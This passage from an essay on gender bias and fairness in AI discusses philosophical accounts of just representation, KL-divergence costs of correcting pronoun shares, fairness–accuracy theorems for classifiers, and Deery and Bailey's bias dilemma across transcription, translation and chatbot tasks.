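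Treating individuals alike is a different aim, because it concerns how the model writes about a surgeon whose sex it already knows. For example, it should present a man and a woman with the same training as equally competent. Gadhia's group ran a test of this kind on 15 other occupations, scoring how favourably each text presented a person's social standing. Before post-training, OLMo 3's stories about women scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than its stories about men. Post-training lowered the scores for both, but less for women. A model could pass such a test and still never make the surgeon a woman when the prompt doesn't specify the surgeon's sex.

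Redress goes beyond equality. For example, a developer might make most fictional surgeons women because the profession excluded women for so long. GPT-4's 80% looks like redress, but we can't tell from the number alone whether anyone intended it. The overall share of women also leaves out rank. In stories by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, surgeons described as "senior", "chief" or "experienced" were less often women than those described as "junior" or "trainee". Someone seeking redress would probably care more about who runs the department than about the overall share.

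### Accuracy and equal standing

Several of these aims treat accuracy as the standard to follow unless there is good reason not to. Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that accuracy is the wrong standard for portrayals of social groups. When developers find that a model misrepresents a group, they often survey its members, train the model to reproduce their answers, and measure how closely it does. This assumes that the group has a definite character. But groups mix, change and disagree internally, so there may be no stable fact about what, say, a traditional wedding looks like. Developers can recruit more varied people to rate outputs, but the usual training method then averages out their disagreements by combining their ratings into a single score.

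Somebody also has to decide which portrayal counts as accurate, and there is no agreement on who has the authority to do so. A company can invite members of a group to take part, but it usually chooses the participants and the questions, and decides whether to act on the answers.

The last objection applies even when everyone agrees on the facts. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched who held those jobs in the United States, but they arguably strengthened associations that give women lower status. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing a more even mix, but also reasonable arguments against it, including the harm to reliability and trust.

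The three objections do not apply equally to every portrayal. Uncertainty about what a group is like matters a great deal for a portrayal of a wedding but much less for one of a surgeon, because anyone can count the share of surgeons who are women after choosing a country and a specialty. For the surgeon, the objection that matters most is that an accurate portrayal can sustain a hierarchy.

As an alternative, Engelmann and Susser adopt the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of participatory parity. On this view, a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. This requires that everyone have enough material resources to take part, and that no entrenched cultural values rank some kinds of people below others. Fraser's example of a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi shows that someone can have enough money and still not be treated as a peer.

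Fraser's standard also limits what a group may demand. Its members have to show that prevailing values deny them parity and that the remedy would not subordinate anyone inside or outside the group. White supremacists who say that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem fail this test, as does a religious minority that wants recognition for practices that keep its own women subordinate. Under this standard, an inaccurate portrayal is unjust only if it denies people parity.

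A developer who applied this standard to the surgeon would look for patterns across many stories, since one story about a male surgeon lowers nobody's standing. The developer would have good reason to change an image generator that never shows a woman as an orthopaedic surgeon, or stories in which women are the trainees and men the chiefs. A pattern in which the arrogant surgeons are men is harder to judge. It insults men, but it also suggests that women surgeons are agreeable by nature, which could count against a woman who gives orders in an operating theatre.

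*It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, 2024) draws on a related view from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. In her view, it demeans them when it expresses that they have lower worth and comes from someone with the power to lower their status. A model that wrote about more cat lovers than dog lovers would wrong nobody. The paper contrasts this with stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which linked women with family, emotions and the body, and men with politics, war and sport. On both Fraser's view and Hellman's, how the story describes the surgeon may matter more than whether she is a woman.

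Neither view specifies what share of women a model's stories should include. Shares of 18%, 50% and 64% could all be compatible with participatory parity, depending on how the stories affect people's standing. Fraser denies that any algorithm could calculate parity, and Engelmann and Susser conclude that the public has to settle such questions by argument. That position is consistent, but a developer has to release a model whose stories include some share of women before the argument is settled. Participatory parity is therefore more useful for finding portrayals that need to change than for choosing their replacements.

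### Restoring what the record left out

The approaches so far change how a model writes, while *Back to the Future* (Talat and Lauscher, 2022) focuses on changing what it learns from. The paper compares building a dataset to writing historical fiction, since both select from the past to tell a story about it. Most datasets favour the accounts of dominant groups, so the paper proposes that developers deliberately include histories those groups suppressed or neglected.

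Talat and Lauscher experimented with "xe", a gender-neutral pronoun that some non-binary people use. In about 1.8 million training sequences from English Wikipedia, they replaced every "he" and "she", in all their grammatical forms, with the matching form of "xe". They then trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, further on the altered text. In the original model, "he" and "she" were generally closer to the word "person" than "xe" was, but after the further training "xe" was closer. This shows that new text can make a marginal word more central to a model's associations. They did not test whether the model then wrote better about people who use the word.

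The proposal and the experiment have opposite effects on fidelity. Adding memoirs and letters by women surgeons that earlier datasets missed makes a model more faithful to what people have written. Adding the photographs that ImageNet lacked likewise does not conflict with fidelity. But nobody wrote a Wikipedia in which no one is "he" or "she", so a model trained on it is less faithful to human writing.

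Recovered texts can only partly correct an inequality. A model can learn from them how women surgeons have described their work, but they will not make women half of the surgeons in the record if hospitals employed few women. They also cannot replace what nobody wrote down, which a developer would have to invent. Talat and Lauscher acknowledge that rewriting is dangerous, because someone who wanted to erase a group from the past could use the same method.

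### Debiasing as conceptual engineering

The experiment with "xe" was an attempt to change how a model treats a category of people. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir argue in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that developers who remove bias from models can also help remove it from human thought. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate revision of concepts. Astronomers did this when they adopted a concept of planet that excludes Pluto, and campaigners did it when they extended the concept of rape to cover rape within marriage. The steps are finding out what a concept is now, deciding what it should be, and getting people to adopt the new version.

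Philosophers have mostly concentrated on definitions, but Rudolph and colleagues also consider prototypes, the typical features people associate with a concept. Someone who agrees that a man can be a nurse may still take a male nurse for a doctor. The definition of "surgeon" already includes women, so a developer who makes a model show more female surgeons is trying to change the prototype. Rudolph and colleagues stress that changing a model's output does not by itself change anyone's concepts, but they expect repeated exposure to have some influence, as it does with other media.

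They also distinguish false associations from ones that are true only because of current social arrangements. A model that overstates women's share of nurses has a false association, while one that gets the share right has a true association that would change if society did. The 18% figure for surgeons seems to be of the second kind, given how fast women's share of trainees has risen. A developer could also leave the prototype alone and change people's beliefs about its cause. Rudolph and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Eleonore Neufeld, who argues that defenders of pit bulls should say that bad owners make the dogs aggressive, instead of denying that the dogs are aggressive. Similarly, a story could have a heroine who is the only woman on the surgical team and show what kept other women out.

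This account makes debiasing sound more ambitious and more worrying. Few institutions can afford to train the largest models, so a handful of companies might revise the concepts of much of the public. Rudolph and colleagues call this a serious risk.

### The case against the stronger aims

One long-standing view, which lawyers call formal equality, holds that justice requires only treating people alike whatever their group. A hospital that gives every applicant the same fair hearing meets this standard even if most of the surgeons it hires are men. On this view, a model likewise meets it by writing equally well about male and female surgeons, since no real woman loses a job when a fictional surgeon is a man. Substantive equality, by contrast, also considers outcomes.

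Unequal shares are not always unjust. Women make up 65.1% of American obstetricians and gynaecologists and 67.2% of paediatricians, and few people see this as a wrong done to men. If people's preferences explain part of the difference between specialties, a model that shows every specialty as half female leaves out a harmless difference. Fraser's theory supports this objection, because under it an uneven distribution is unjust only where the distribution undermines parity.

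The most serious objection is that a developer has no mandate. Its users disagree, often along political lines, about why women are rare in surgery and whether anyone should do something about it. When a company decides how often a surgeon is a woman, it takes a side on behalf of millions of people who never chose it to represent them. A newspaper with a political slant prints the same slant for all its readers, who can recognise it and buy another paper, but someone who asks a model for one story sees one surgeon and cannot detect the pattern. Written rules don't remove the problem. Rudolph and colleagues quote a 2022 rule under which human raters had to mark down stereotypes and other "harmful generalising statements", but the raters still had to decide which generalisations were harmful.

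But when the prompt says only "a surgeon", there is no individual yet to treat fairly or unfairly, so equal treatment permits a model to make every such surgeon a man. Someone who accepts this because the share does not matter cannot use equal treatment to object to GPT-4's 80% either. To object to one share and not the other, they need a further principle, such as accuracy, and they have to say which population the share should match.

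There is evidence that preferences don't explain everything. Clinical Services Journal's *RCS England publishes 'Parents in Surgery' report* describes surgeons who experienced discrimination or felt judged for being pregnant, having children or working part-time. Some trainees feared that even discussing flexible working would harm their job prospects. RCS England's *Widening gender gap threatens hard-won gains for women in surgery* cites research in which female orthopaedic trainees assisted in a greater proportion of cases than their male colleagues, which may mean they had fewer chances to lead an operation. This evidence makes it hard to treat women's present share of surgeons as the result of free choice. But it doesn't show that women would make up half of surgeons without these barriers, so it only weakly supports equal shares in stories. It also concerns working conditions, which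 belong to the material side of Fraser's theory and which stories can't correct.

The usual reply to the mandate objection is that a developer cannot avoid taking a side. Yun and colleagues argue that matching a model to the status quo is itself a strong moral position, since it assumes that the status quo is worth reproducing, and that choosing which statistics to match is a political act. No default is neutral, but some depend on more assumptions than others. Stopping an image generator from exaggerating a gap relies on a count that people on both sides can check, while showing most surgeons as women to redress past exclusion relies on a view of what society owes to whom, which many users reject.

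The objection is therefore stronger against more ambitious aims, and weakest where the user keeps the decision. A developer needs little authority to leave the surgeon's sex unstated, ask the user, or publish the default and let users change it. A company would need a public justification to set a numerical target for everyone. None of the four models in Menz's test came with such a justification for its share of women surgeons, which ranged from 36% to 80%.

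## Is the conflict a matter of mathematics?

A developer who wants half of a model's fictional nurses to be men can calculate exactly how far that target moves the model from its training text. No engineering can reduce that distance, so for this comparison the conflict is a mathematical fact. Similar results hold for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "qualified" and "unqualified". But all these results depend on the standard the model is compared with, and other researchers have proved that a fairness requirement can make a classifier more accurate when measured against a different standard.

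### What one pronoun costs

The KL divergence that next-word training reduces has an exact formula. If P(x) is the share of outcome x in the training text and Q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is the average, over the training text, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability P to the model's probability Q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, because ln t never exceeds t − 1, so −D = Σ P ln(Q/P) is at most Σ (Q − P), which is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

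The usual training penalty is the average of −ln Q(x) over the same text, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + D(P‖Q).

The term −Σ P ln P is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the penalty only by lowering the divergence. In the earlier doctor example, the minimum penalty of 0.61 was the entropy. The model with even odds had a penalty of 0.69 because its divergence from the text was 0.08.

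Now suppose that texts call nurses "she" 90% of the time and that a corrected model says "she" 50% of the time. A faithful model's penalty averages 0.325 nats per pronoun and the corrected model's averages 0.693. The difference is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits.

The formula uses only the two percentages, so the extra loss would be the same for a larger model or a better training method. It also rises faster the further the model moves from the data. At 70% "she", halfway to the target, the extra loss is 0.116 nats, less than a third of what it is at the target.

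The correction barely raises a model's average loss over all its writing. If one word in 10,000 is a pronoun for a nurse, the average loss per word rises by about 0.00004 nats. For a model whose loss was 3 nats per word, that would be an increase of roughly a thousandth of one percent, which a developer who tracked only the overall loss would never notice. The difference would be easy to see in the pronouns for nurses alone. If twenty of them from the corpus include 18 "she" and two "he", the faithful model gives that sequence a probability about 1,600 times as high as the corrected model does.

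So the weak version of the claim is true, since each step towards even odds reduces fidelity somewhat, but the loss is too small to raise concern about the model's general command of language. These figures describe an ideal correction that changes only the pronoun.

### The smallest correction

Many models would say "she" half the time, and some of them differ from the original far more than others. To find the closest, let a(x) be the probability that the original model gives to each possible text x about a nurse. The "she" texts have a total probability of 0.9 and the "he" texts a total of 0.1. In the new model c, each set must total 0.5. The divergence of the new model from the old one then splits up as follows:

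D(c‖a) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 D("she" texts) + 0.5 D("he" texts).

The first two terms come to 0.511 nats, and the target alone fixes them. The last two measure how much the proportions have changed among the "she" texts and among the "he" texts, and they are zero if nothing has changed within either set. The smallest correction therefore multiplies the probability of every "she" text by 5/9 and of every "he" text by 5. (The figure of 0.511 differs from the earlier 0.368 because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The same corrected model is closest in both directions.)

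This solution makes everything in the corpus about male nurses five times as frequent, including the stereotypes. If a patient mistakes a male nurse for a doctor in three of every hundred texts about nurses, the same mistake will appear in fifteen of every hundred after the correction. Writers tend to remark on the unexpected, so those who write about male nurses may well dwell on how odd it is for a man to be a nurse.

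The correction can create an imbalance that the corpus did not have. Suppose that the nurse is promoted in 10% of the "she" texts and 20% of the "he" texts. In the original model, men are 18% of the promoted nurses. In the corrected model they are 67%, although it now writes about men and women equally often. A developer could add a second requirement, that men and women be promoted at the same rate. The smallest change that meets it promotes one nurse in seven of either sex and adds only 0.01 nats to the 0.511. Fidelity is hardly an obstacle here, but it is difficult to know which of the many patterns in the texts to look for.

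*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) turns the general form of this calculation into a method for language models. The developer sets the desired averages, for example that half of all texts mention a woman. The model closest to the original that meets them multiplies each text's probability by e raised to a weighted sum of the text's features, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the nurse example, the only feature is the word "she", and its weight is −ln 9. Any other model that meets the same target diverges further from the original, and the extra divergence equals its divergence from the closest model. If the developer also rewrote the stories about male nurses, the total would be 0.511 nats plus a further amount for the rewriting.

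The formula gives relative scores to finished texts, but it can't be used to generate text word by word. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate the distribution that the formula defines. They started from a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and set a target of 50%. The exact solution would make biographies of women 6.8 times as frequent. The trained model reached about 36%, about two thirds of the way to the target.

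They also tried to change four professions at once. The targets were 40% each for scientists and artists, and 10% each for business people and athletes. Scientists rose from 1.5% of the biographies to about 20%, and artists rose from about 10% to 31.6%. Business people ended at 10.2% and athletes at 11.9%. The hardest request was for biographies of scientists only, half of them women. In that case, 74.7% of the output was about scientists and 28.8% was about women.

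These shortfalls came from imperfect training rather than from the need for fidelity. A distribution that meets every target exactly exists, and Khalifa and colleagues had its formula, but their training did not fully reach it. Cruder methods lose far more fidelity than the target requires. In tests that aimed for very positive sentences, a model trained only to maximise a reward produced strings such as "performance performance performance". Another method, which penalised the model for straying from the original, still wrote the same sentence thanking supporters of journalism in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. When a corrected model writes noticeably worse, the cause may be the method rather than the target.

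### Classifiers and base rates

Requiring equality can force errors in a classifier that judges real people, because those judgments have correct answers, whereas a story about an imagined nurse has none.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. Demographic parity requires the employer's program to accept the same share of each group. If it accepts 40 men and 40 women, at best it rejects ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women. If it accepts 50 of each, it can judge every man correctly but must accept at least 20 unqualified women. If it accepts 30 of each, it must reject at least 20 qualified men. In each case, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the gap between the base rates.

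Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier accepts two groups at the same rate, their error rates must sum to at least the difference between their base rates, the shares of each group that are qualified. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate, because every surplus acceptance or rejection is a mistake. If the classifier accepts a share q of both groups, whose base rates are b₁ and b₂, the error rates are at least |b₁ − q| and |b₂ − q|. These sum to at least |b₁ − b₂| for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of half that gap or more. If the acceptance rates are close but not equal, the minimum sum falls by the difference between them.

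The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If women were a tenth of the applicants, a program that accepted half of each group could be wrong about 2% of all applicants but 20% of the women. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a minority. Which group bears the mistakes depends on where the employer sets the common acceptance rate, which the bound doesn't determine.

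Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on data from the 1994 American census, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. Because of this 19.7-point gap, a model that labels equal shares of men and women as high earners must have error rates for the two sexes that sum to at least 0.197. An ordinary neural network had error rates summing to 0.275, and the shares of men and women it labelled as high earners differed by 0.189. Zhao and Gordon then trained it against a second network that predicted each person's sex from the first network's internal features. With a fairly strong penalty for correct predictions of sex, the difference between the shares fell to 0.032 and the sum of the error rates rose to 0.295. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the difference only to 0.028 but raised the sum to 0.360.

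Zhao and Gordon take the results as agreeing with their theory, and the direction of the change does agree. But the ordinary network's errors already exceeded 0.197, so the theorem did not require them to rise. Most of the disparity disappeared with the first two points of added error, and most of the further increase in error barely reduced it. The theorem gives a minimum for the errors, and a particular method's errors may be well above that minimum for reasons specific to the method.

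The bound also applies only to demographic parity. A perfect classifier makes no errors in either group, so it meets any requirement that error rates be equal. Zhao and Gordon recount earlier work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that, when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot both make each kind of error equally often in the two groups and give equally reliable predictions for both. These two ideas of fairness conflict, and giving up accuracy does not, in general, resolve the conflict.

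### What we care about, what we observe, what we decide

The employer's example assumed that 50 men and 30 women really were qualified. In practice the employer would have only records, which can be wrong about what they are supposed to measure. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, describe an algorithm in American health care that used patients' past costs to represent their medical needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so even a program that predicted costs perfectly would have been wrong about who was ill. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score.

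*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes such cases using three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which one would ideally base a decision, such as a university applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains measurements, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes, here admission or rejection. An algorithm only connects the observed space to the decision space, but whether it is fair depends on how the decisions relate to the construct space, which nobody can see.

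Any guarantee of fairness therefore needs an assumption about what nobody can see. Friedler and colleagues identify two such assumptions that earlier researchers had relied on, mostly without stating them. "What you see is what you get" means that people with similar records really are similar, up to a small error. "We're all equal" means that every group has nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter.

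If what you see is what you get, a university can treat applicants fairly by giving similar outcomes to those with similar records. But when the only outcomes are yes and no, there must be a cut-off, and two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. If we're all equal, the university can avoid discrimination by giving every group nearly the same distribution of outcomes, however distorted the records are. Because this guarantee applies only to groups, it doesn't ensure that the best applicants in each group get the places.

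Each procedure fails under the other's assumption. Requiring equal outcomes holds back members of the better-qualified group if the records are accurate and the groups differ, while treating similar records alike passes on any distortion in the records against one group. When records show a clear gap between groups, at least one of the two assumptions must be false, and it may be impossible to tell which from the data alone.

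Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal" that is important to the claim about models. On this reading, the groups may well differ at the time of the decision, but only because of circumstances outside anyone's control, such as bad schools, and the university should decide as if they did not differ. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the first is a factual claim about applicants and the second is a view about what society owes them.

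Both assumptions are extremes, and Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think neither is likely to hold exactly. They propose a range of positions in between, and object to a model when the gap in its outputs exceeds the gap in the quality that matters. Suppose records of rearrest differ by 20 points between two groups, and 12 of those points arise because the police arrest one group more readily for the same crimes. A model's predictions could then differ by up to eight points without amplifying any real difference. Demographic parity would require no gap, and training on the records would push the gap towards 20 points.

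*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) supports a similar conclusion with a philosophical argument. Binns imagines an employer that adjusts its model to favour men less. A man is then refused an interview, while women with very similar qualifications get one. Binns argues that apparent conflicts like this between individual and group fairness come from unstated assumptions about the facts and the purpose of the decision, rather than from rival principles. If the women's qualifications on paper understate what they can do, the man was less suited to the job than they were. Otherwise, supporters of either kind of fairness could accept his complaint.

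### When fairness makes a classifier more accurate

In the job applicant example, 50 of the women might have been qualified, but a prejudiced manager marked 20 of them as unqualified. A program that copies the records perfectly is wrong about those 20 women. A program that accepts the 50 qualified men and the 50 qualified women satisfies demographic parity and makes no mistakes, but an auditor who scores it against the manager's records will think it is wrong about a fifth of the women. The bound still holds for error measured against the records, but when error is measured against the applicants' actual qualifications, the base rates are equal and the minimum error is zero.

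*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) simulated this situation. Each artificial person had a true label and a recorded label, and the researchers controlled how often prejudice made the two differ. They trained several classifiers on the recorded labels, some with a term that rewarded equal acceptance rates, and scored them against both sets of labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the recorded labels, as earlier studies had found, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the true labels. Their lead grew with the amount of prejudice in the records.

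In these simulations the true labels did not depend on group membership, so "we're all equal" held by construction. Wick and colleagues admit that their finding can look like an assumption restated as a result. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness alone does not produce accuracy. The reply is sound, because in the example with the manager, parity requires only that the program accept 20 more women, whether or not they are qualified. If the program picks 20 unqualified women, it is wrong about 40 women instead of 20.

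Wick's group also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They took real reoffending data from a Florida county, treated its labels as the truth and added artificial prejudice. In the version where the groups' true rates differed, the fairness term made the classifiers less accurate when the added prejudice was small, but more accurate when it was large enough. So a fairness requirement based on a false assumption can still improve accuracy if the records are further from the truth than the assumption is.

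Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a stronger result for a different requirement, equal opportunity, under which a classifier must accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. Their proof covers data in which qualified members of a disadvantaged group are often missing or mislabeled, and it shows how badly ordinary training can fail on such data. For example, if 60 of 90 women who look promising on paper are qualified, but two thirds of those 60 never enter the records, the data contain 20 qualified women and 30 unqualified ones. The rule that makes the fewest errors on these data rejects all the women who look promising on paper.

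Equal opportunity blocks this rule because a program that rejected every qualified woman would also have to reject every qualified man. That would cause many errors, since men are the majority and their records are accurate. Blum and Stangl show that, among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest errors on the distorted data is also the best on the true data.

The result depends on several conditions:

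- The groups have the same true base rate, and the best possible rule is wrong equally often in both.
- The distortion affects qualified members of the disadvantaged group at random, whatever their other characteristics.
- The disadvantaged group is not too large and the cases are not too hard to predict. If it makes up at most a third of the population, the best rule's error rate must be below a quarter.
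- The classifier has unlimited data.

In return, the distortion can be almost arbitrarily severe. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) relaxes some of these conditions. Its result holds for any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and withstands small changes, and that the distortion stays within certain limits.

Demographic parity does not recover the best rule in Blum and Stangl's setting. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are qualified, but half of the qualified women are missing from the records. Only a third of the remaining women are qualified. A program that judged everyone correctly would accept half of the men and a third of the women in the data, so it would fail a parity test on that data. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if the selection of records has worked against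 one group and not the other, even a perfectly fair model will usually show a gap when tested on those records. A developer who closed the gap would make the model less fair. Wick's group saw this happen with two of the fairness methods, which overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group as the selection of the training data became more skewed.

Most of this evidence comes from theorems and simulations, because real data rarely include the true labels. *ABCFair* (2024) is a partial exception, since it tested fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The classifiers were trained on the biased labels. As they became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best against the biased labels, which is the usual test, did worse against the unbiased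 ones. This is a single dataset, but the result suggests that developers who choose a method by its accuracy on biased records may be choosing the wrong one.

The developer still has to know that the records are distorted, and how. Data can rule out some explanations. In an invented dataset from Favier and colleagues, every man with a doctorate received a favourable decision and every man with only a bachelor's degree an unfavourable one. Prejudice that altered men's recorded decisions at random would have left exceptions, so the men's recorded success rate of 71% must be their true one. Two thirds of the women with doctorates also succeeded, so prejudice can have denied women at most a third of the favourable decisions they would otherwise have received. Their true rate is then at most 41%, so such prejudice cannot explain the whole gap between men and women. But data that fit one distortion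 usually fit many, and Favier's group conclude that only outside knowledge can establish which one occurred.

### Changing the target or the question

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes Menon and Williamson's theorem that a classifier can maximize both accuracy and fairness only if the correct label is independent of group membership. Wick and colleagues remark that this supposedly extreme case is simply "we're all equal". Whether accuracy and fairness conflict therefore depends on which labels count as correct, and the same is true for the nurses.

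Suppose that 85% of nurses are women, but texts refer to nurses as "she" 90% of the time. A model that copies the texts has a divergence of 0.012 nats from the workforce. Lowering its share of "she" to 85% moves it away from the texts but reduces this divergence to zero. Any share between 79% and 90% is closer to the workforce than the texts are, so a developer who wants the model to match the workforce loses nothing by correcting it within that range.

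A share of 50%, by contrast, diverges from the workforce by 0.270 nats, over twenty times as much as the texts do. It could count as accurate only if the target were a world in which half of all nurses are men. A developer may have good reasons to aim at such a world, and the second reading of "we're all equal" is one way to state them. But the model would then be normatively correct rather than descriptively accurate, and calling it accurate would hide the developer's choice of target. The results on distorted records do not help here, because in the health-care case the records missed patients' real needs, while under historical bias the records may accurately describe an unequal world.

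The conflict also arises only when both goals apply to the same prompt. A language model has a separate probability distribution for every prompt, and its overall divergence from the corpus is a weighted average of its divergence on each one, so it can depart from the corpus on one prompt without departing from it on another. Mathematically, one model can therefore do both things described earlier, giving the true statistic when asked for it and an even mix when asked for a portrayal. Training might fail to keep these behaviors separate, but that failure would come from the training methods, not the mathematics. Arguments that no general-purpose model can be fair are likewise based on the variety of its users and uses, not on this calculation.

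## Is it ever right to repeat an accurate but unjust pattern?

If a model can reflect what people have written on some prompts and depart from it on others, its developer has to decide when it should do each. Most people would agree that a court reporter should include a witness's racist remarks in the transcript, and that a receptionist shouldn't repeat them to visitors. It is harder to explain why the cases differ and what the difference means for a model that has to do both jobs.

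### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey consider a model that accurately represents how people use language, including the sexist ways they use it. If the developer leaves the model alone, it may spread the sexism to many more readers than the original writers reached. If the developer debiases the model, it spreads less sexism but also withholds information that people could use to recognise and oppose sexism.

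Losing accuracy can do moral harm, though developers tend to think of it as a technical problem. To show this, Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. If someone robs a shop in front of it, the iBlur blurs the robber, and the police can't identify them from the footage. An ordinary camera serves justice better because it records the wrongdoing. But bias can make real cameras inaccurate too. Kodak's early printing process matched skin tones to a picture of a white model, so darker faces came out oversaturated or underlit. In that case, a more accurate camera would also have been fairer.

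The dilemma therefore depends on whether the model is accurate in the first place. Deery and Bailey name the four possible combinations:

| | Outputs are as they ought to be | Outputs are not as they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is accurate** | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| **Model is inaccurate** | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

Deery and Bailey think Utopia-land is out of reach as long as people express prejudice in the texts that models learn from. The dilemma arises only in Dilemma-land, where the outputs are wrong because they are accurate. In Disaster-land, a developer can correct the outputs without losing anything worth keeping. Gemma's stories about marijuana belong there, since they repeated a stereotype that the survey contradicted. Deery and Bailey doubt that even the image search for "CEO" is a real case of the dilemma, because search results depend on the engine's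 design and on people who have learned to influence it.

This condition narrows the dilemma a great deal, because deployed assistants match neither the workforce nor the spread of people's opinions. But better data would not remove it. Deery and Bailey imagine a model trained on all the language that people in every group have ever produced. It would still associate "nurse" with "she", because that is how people have talked.

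Which combination a model falls under also depends on its target. For example, the earlier model, which uses "she" for nurses as often as the texts do, is in Dilemma-land if its target is the texts but in Disaster-land if its target is the workforce.

### From transcripts to conversation

Deery and Bailey recommend deciding case by case, and discuss several language tasks in order of how much room each leaves for correction. Their test sentence is "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", a loose paraphrase that circulates online under Aristotle's name.

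A speech recognition program has to write the words a person speaks, even when they repeat an unjust pattern. Deery and Bailey describe a viewer who relies on live captions because the television has lost its sound during a speech by Donald Trump. If the captions replaced his words with an eloquent discourse on feminism, the viewer could not hold him to what he had said.

A translator can do slightly more to correct inequality, because a sentence usually has several acceptable translations. But the translation must keep any sexism in the original, so the translator has a choice only where the original is ambiguous. For example, the Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but Google Translate used to translate "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor". In 2018 Google began to offer both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor".

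The change did not help when the surrounding text made the person's gender clear. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, and the result referred to the brother as "she". Google may have fixed this since. The error was both a mistranslation and a stereotype, so here too correcting it would not have reduced accuracy.

An image caption leaves out most of what a picture contains, so its writer can choose among many true descriptions. For a photograph of a woman kitesurfing, "Woman kitesurfing" is a good caption and "Proton" is a false one. "A disobedient wife" would be sexist even if the woman really had defied a husband who forbade her to kitesurf. A developer can rule out that caption without making the program produce a false one, because other true captions are available.

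A chatbot should never reply with the test sentence when a user asks how obedient a wife should be. But Deery and Bailey add in a footnote that the chatbot may give the sentence as Aristotle's view if the user asks what Aristotle said.

### Does the dilemma survive once the task is fixed?

The footnote suggests that many apparent conflicts between accuracy and justice disappear once it is clear which task the user has set. The same sentence can be acceptable as a report but not as advice. Someone who asks about Aristotle is not asking how to live, and someone who wants advice about marriage loses nothing when the chatbot leaves out an ancient opinion.

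Sometimes a request doesn't show what the person needs. A person who searches for pictures of chief executives may be a designer who needs an illustration or a campaigner who wants to see how few of them are women. The search engine shows both the same page. Deery and Bailey share Silk's worry that adding women to the page could hide the disparity, although the actual percentage would be more useful to the campaigner than any set of pictures.

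The developer of a general model has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because other companies will adapt the model to tasks the developer cannot foresee. Deery and Bailey favour keeping such a model accurate and controlling its outputs in each application. This approach depends on output controls working.

Some clear tasks also produce a conflict because they require a guess about a real person. Suppose a program transcribes hospital recordings in which speakers refer to a nurse as "she" 90% of the time. When a recording is noisy, the program can identify the pronoun from the sound alone with 80% accuracy. In 100 noisy references, speakers say "she" 90 times, and the program misidentifies 18 of those as "he". Speakers say "he" ten times, and the program identifies eight of those correctly. So when the program detects "he", the speaker said it in only 8 of 26 cases, or 31%.

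A program that minimises its errors will therefore write "she" every time. It makes ten errors in 100 references, whereas a program that relied on the sound alone would make 20. But all ten errors record a male nurse as a woman. Clarifying the task cannot remove this conflict, because everyone already agrees that the task is to write down what the speaker said. The program could mark the pronoun as uncertain, but if it has to choose, the most accurate policy leaves no male nurses in the transcript.

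### The coat check

Philosophers have debated the same problem in people. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, begins with similar arithmetic from a CIA manual. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese. The chance that the fighter was Cambodian is only 41%. People who put it near 80% are ignoring the base rate, a standard error of reasoning.

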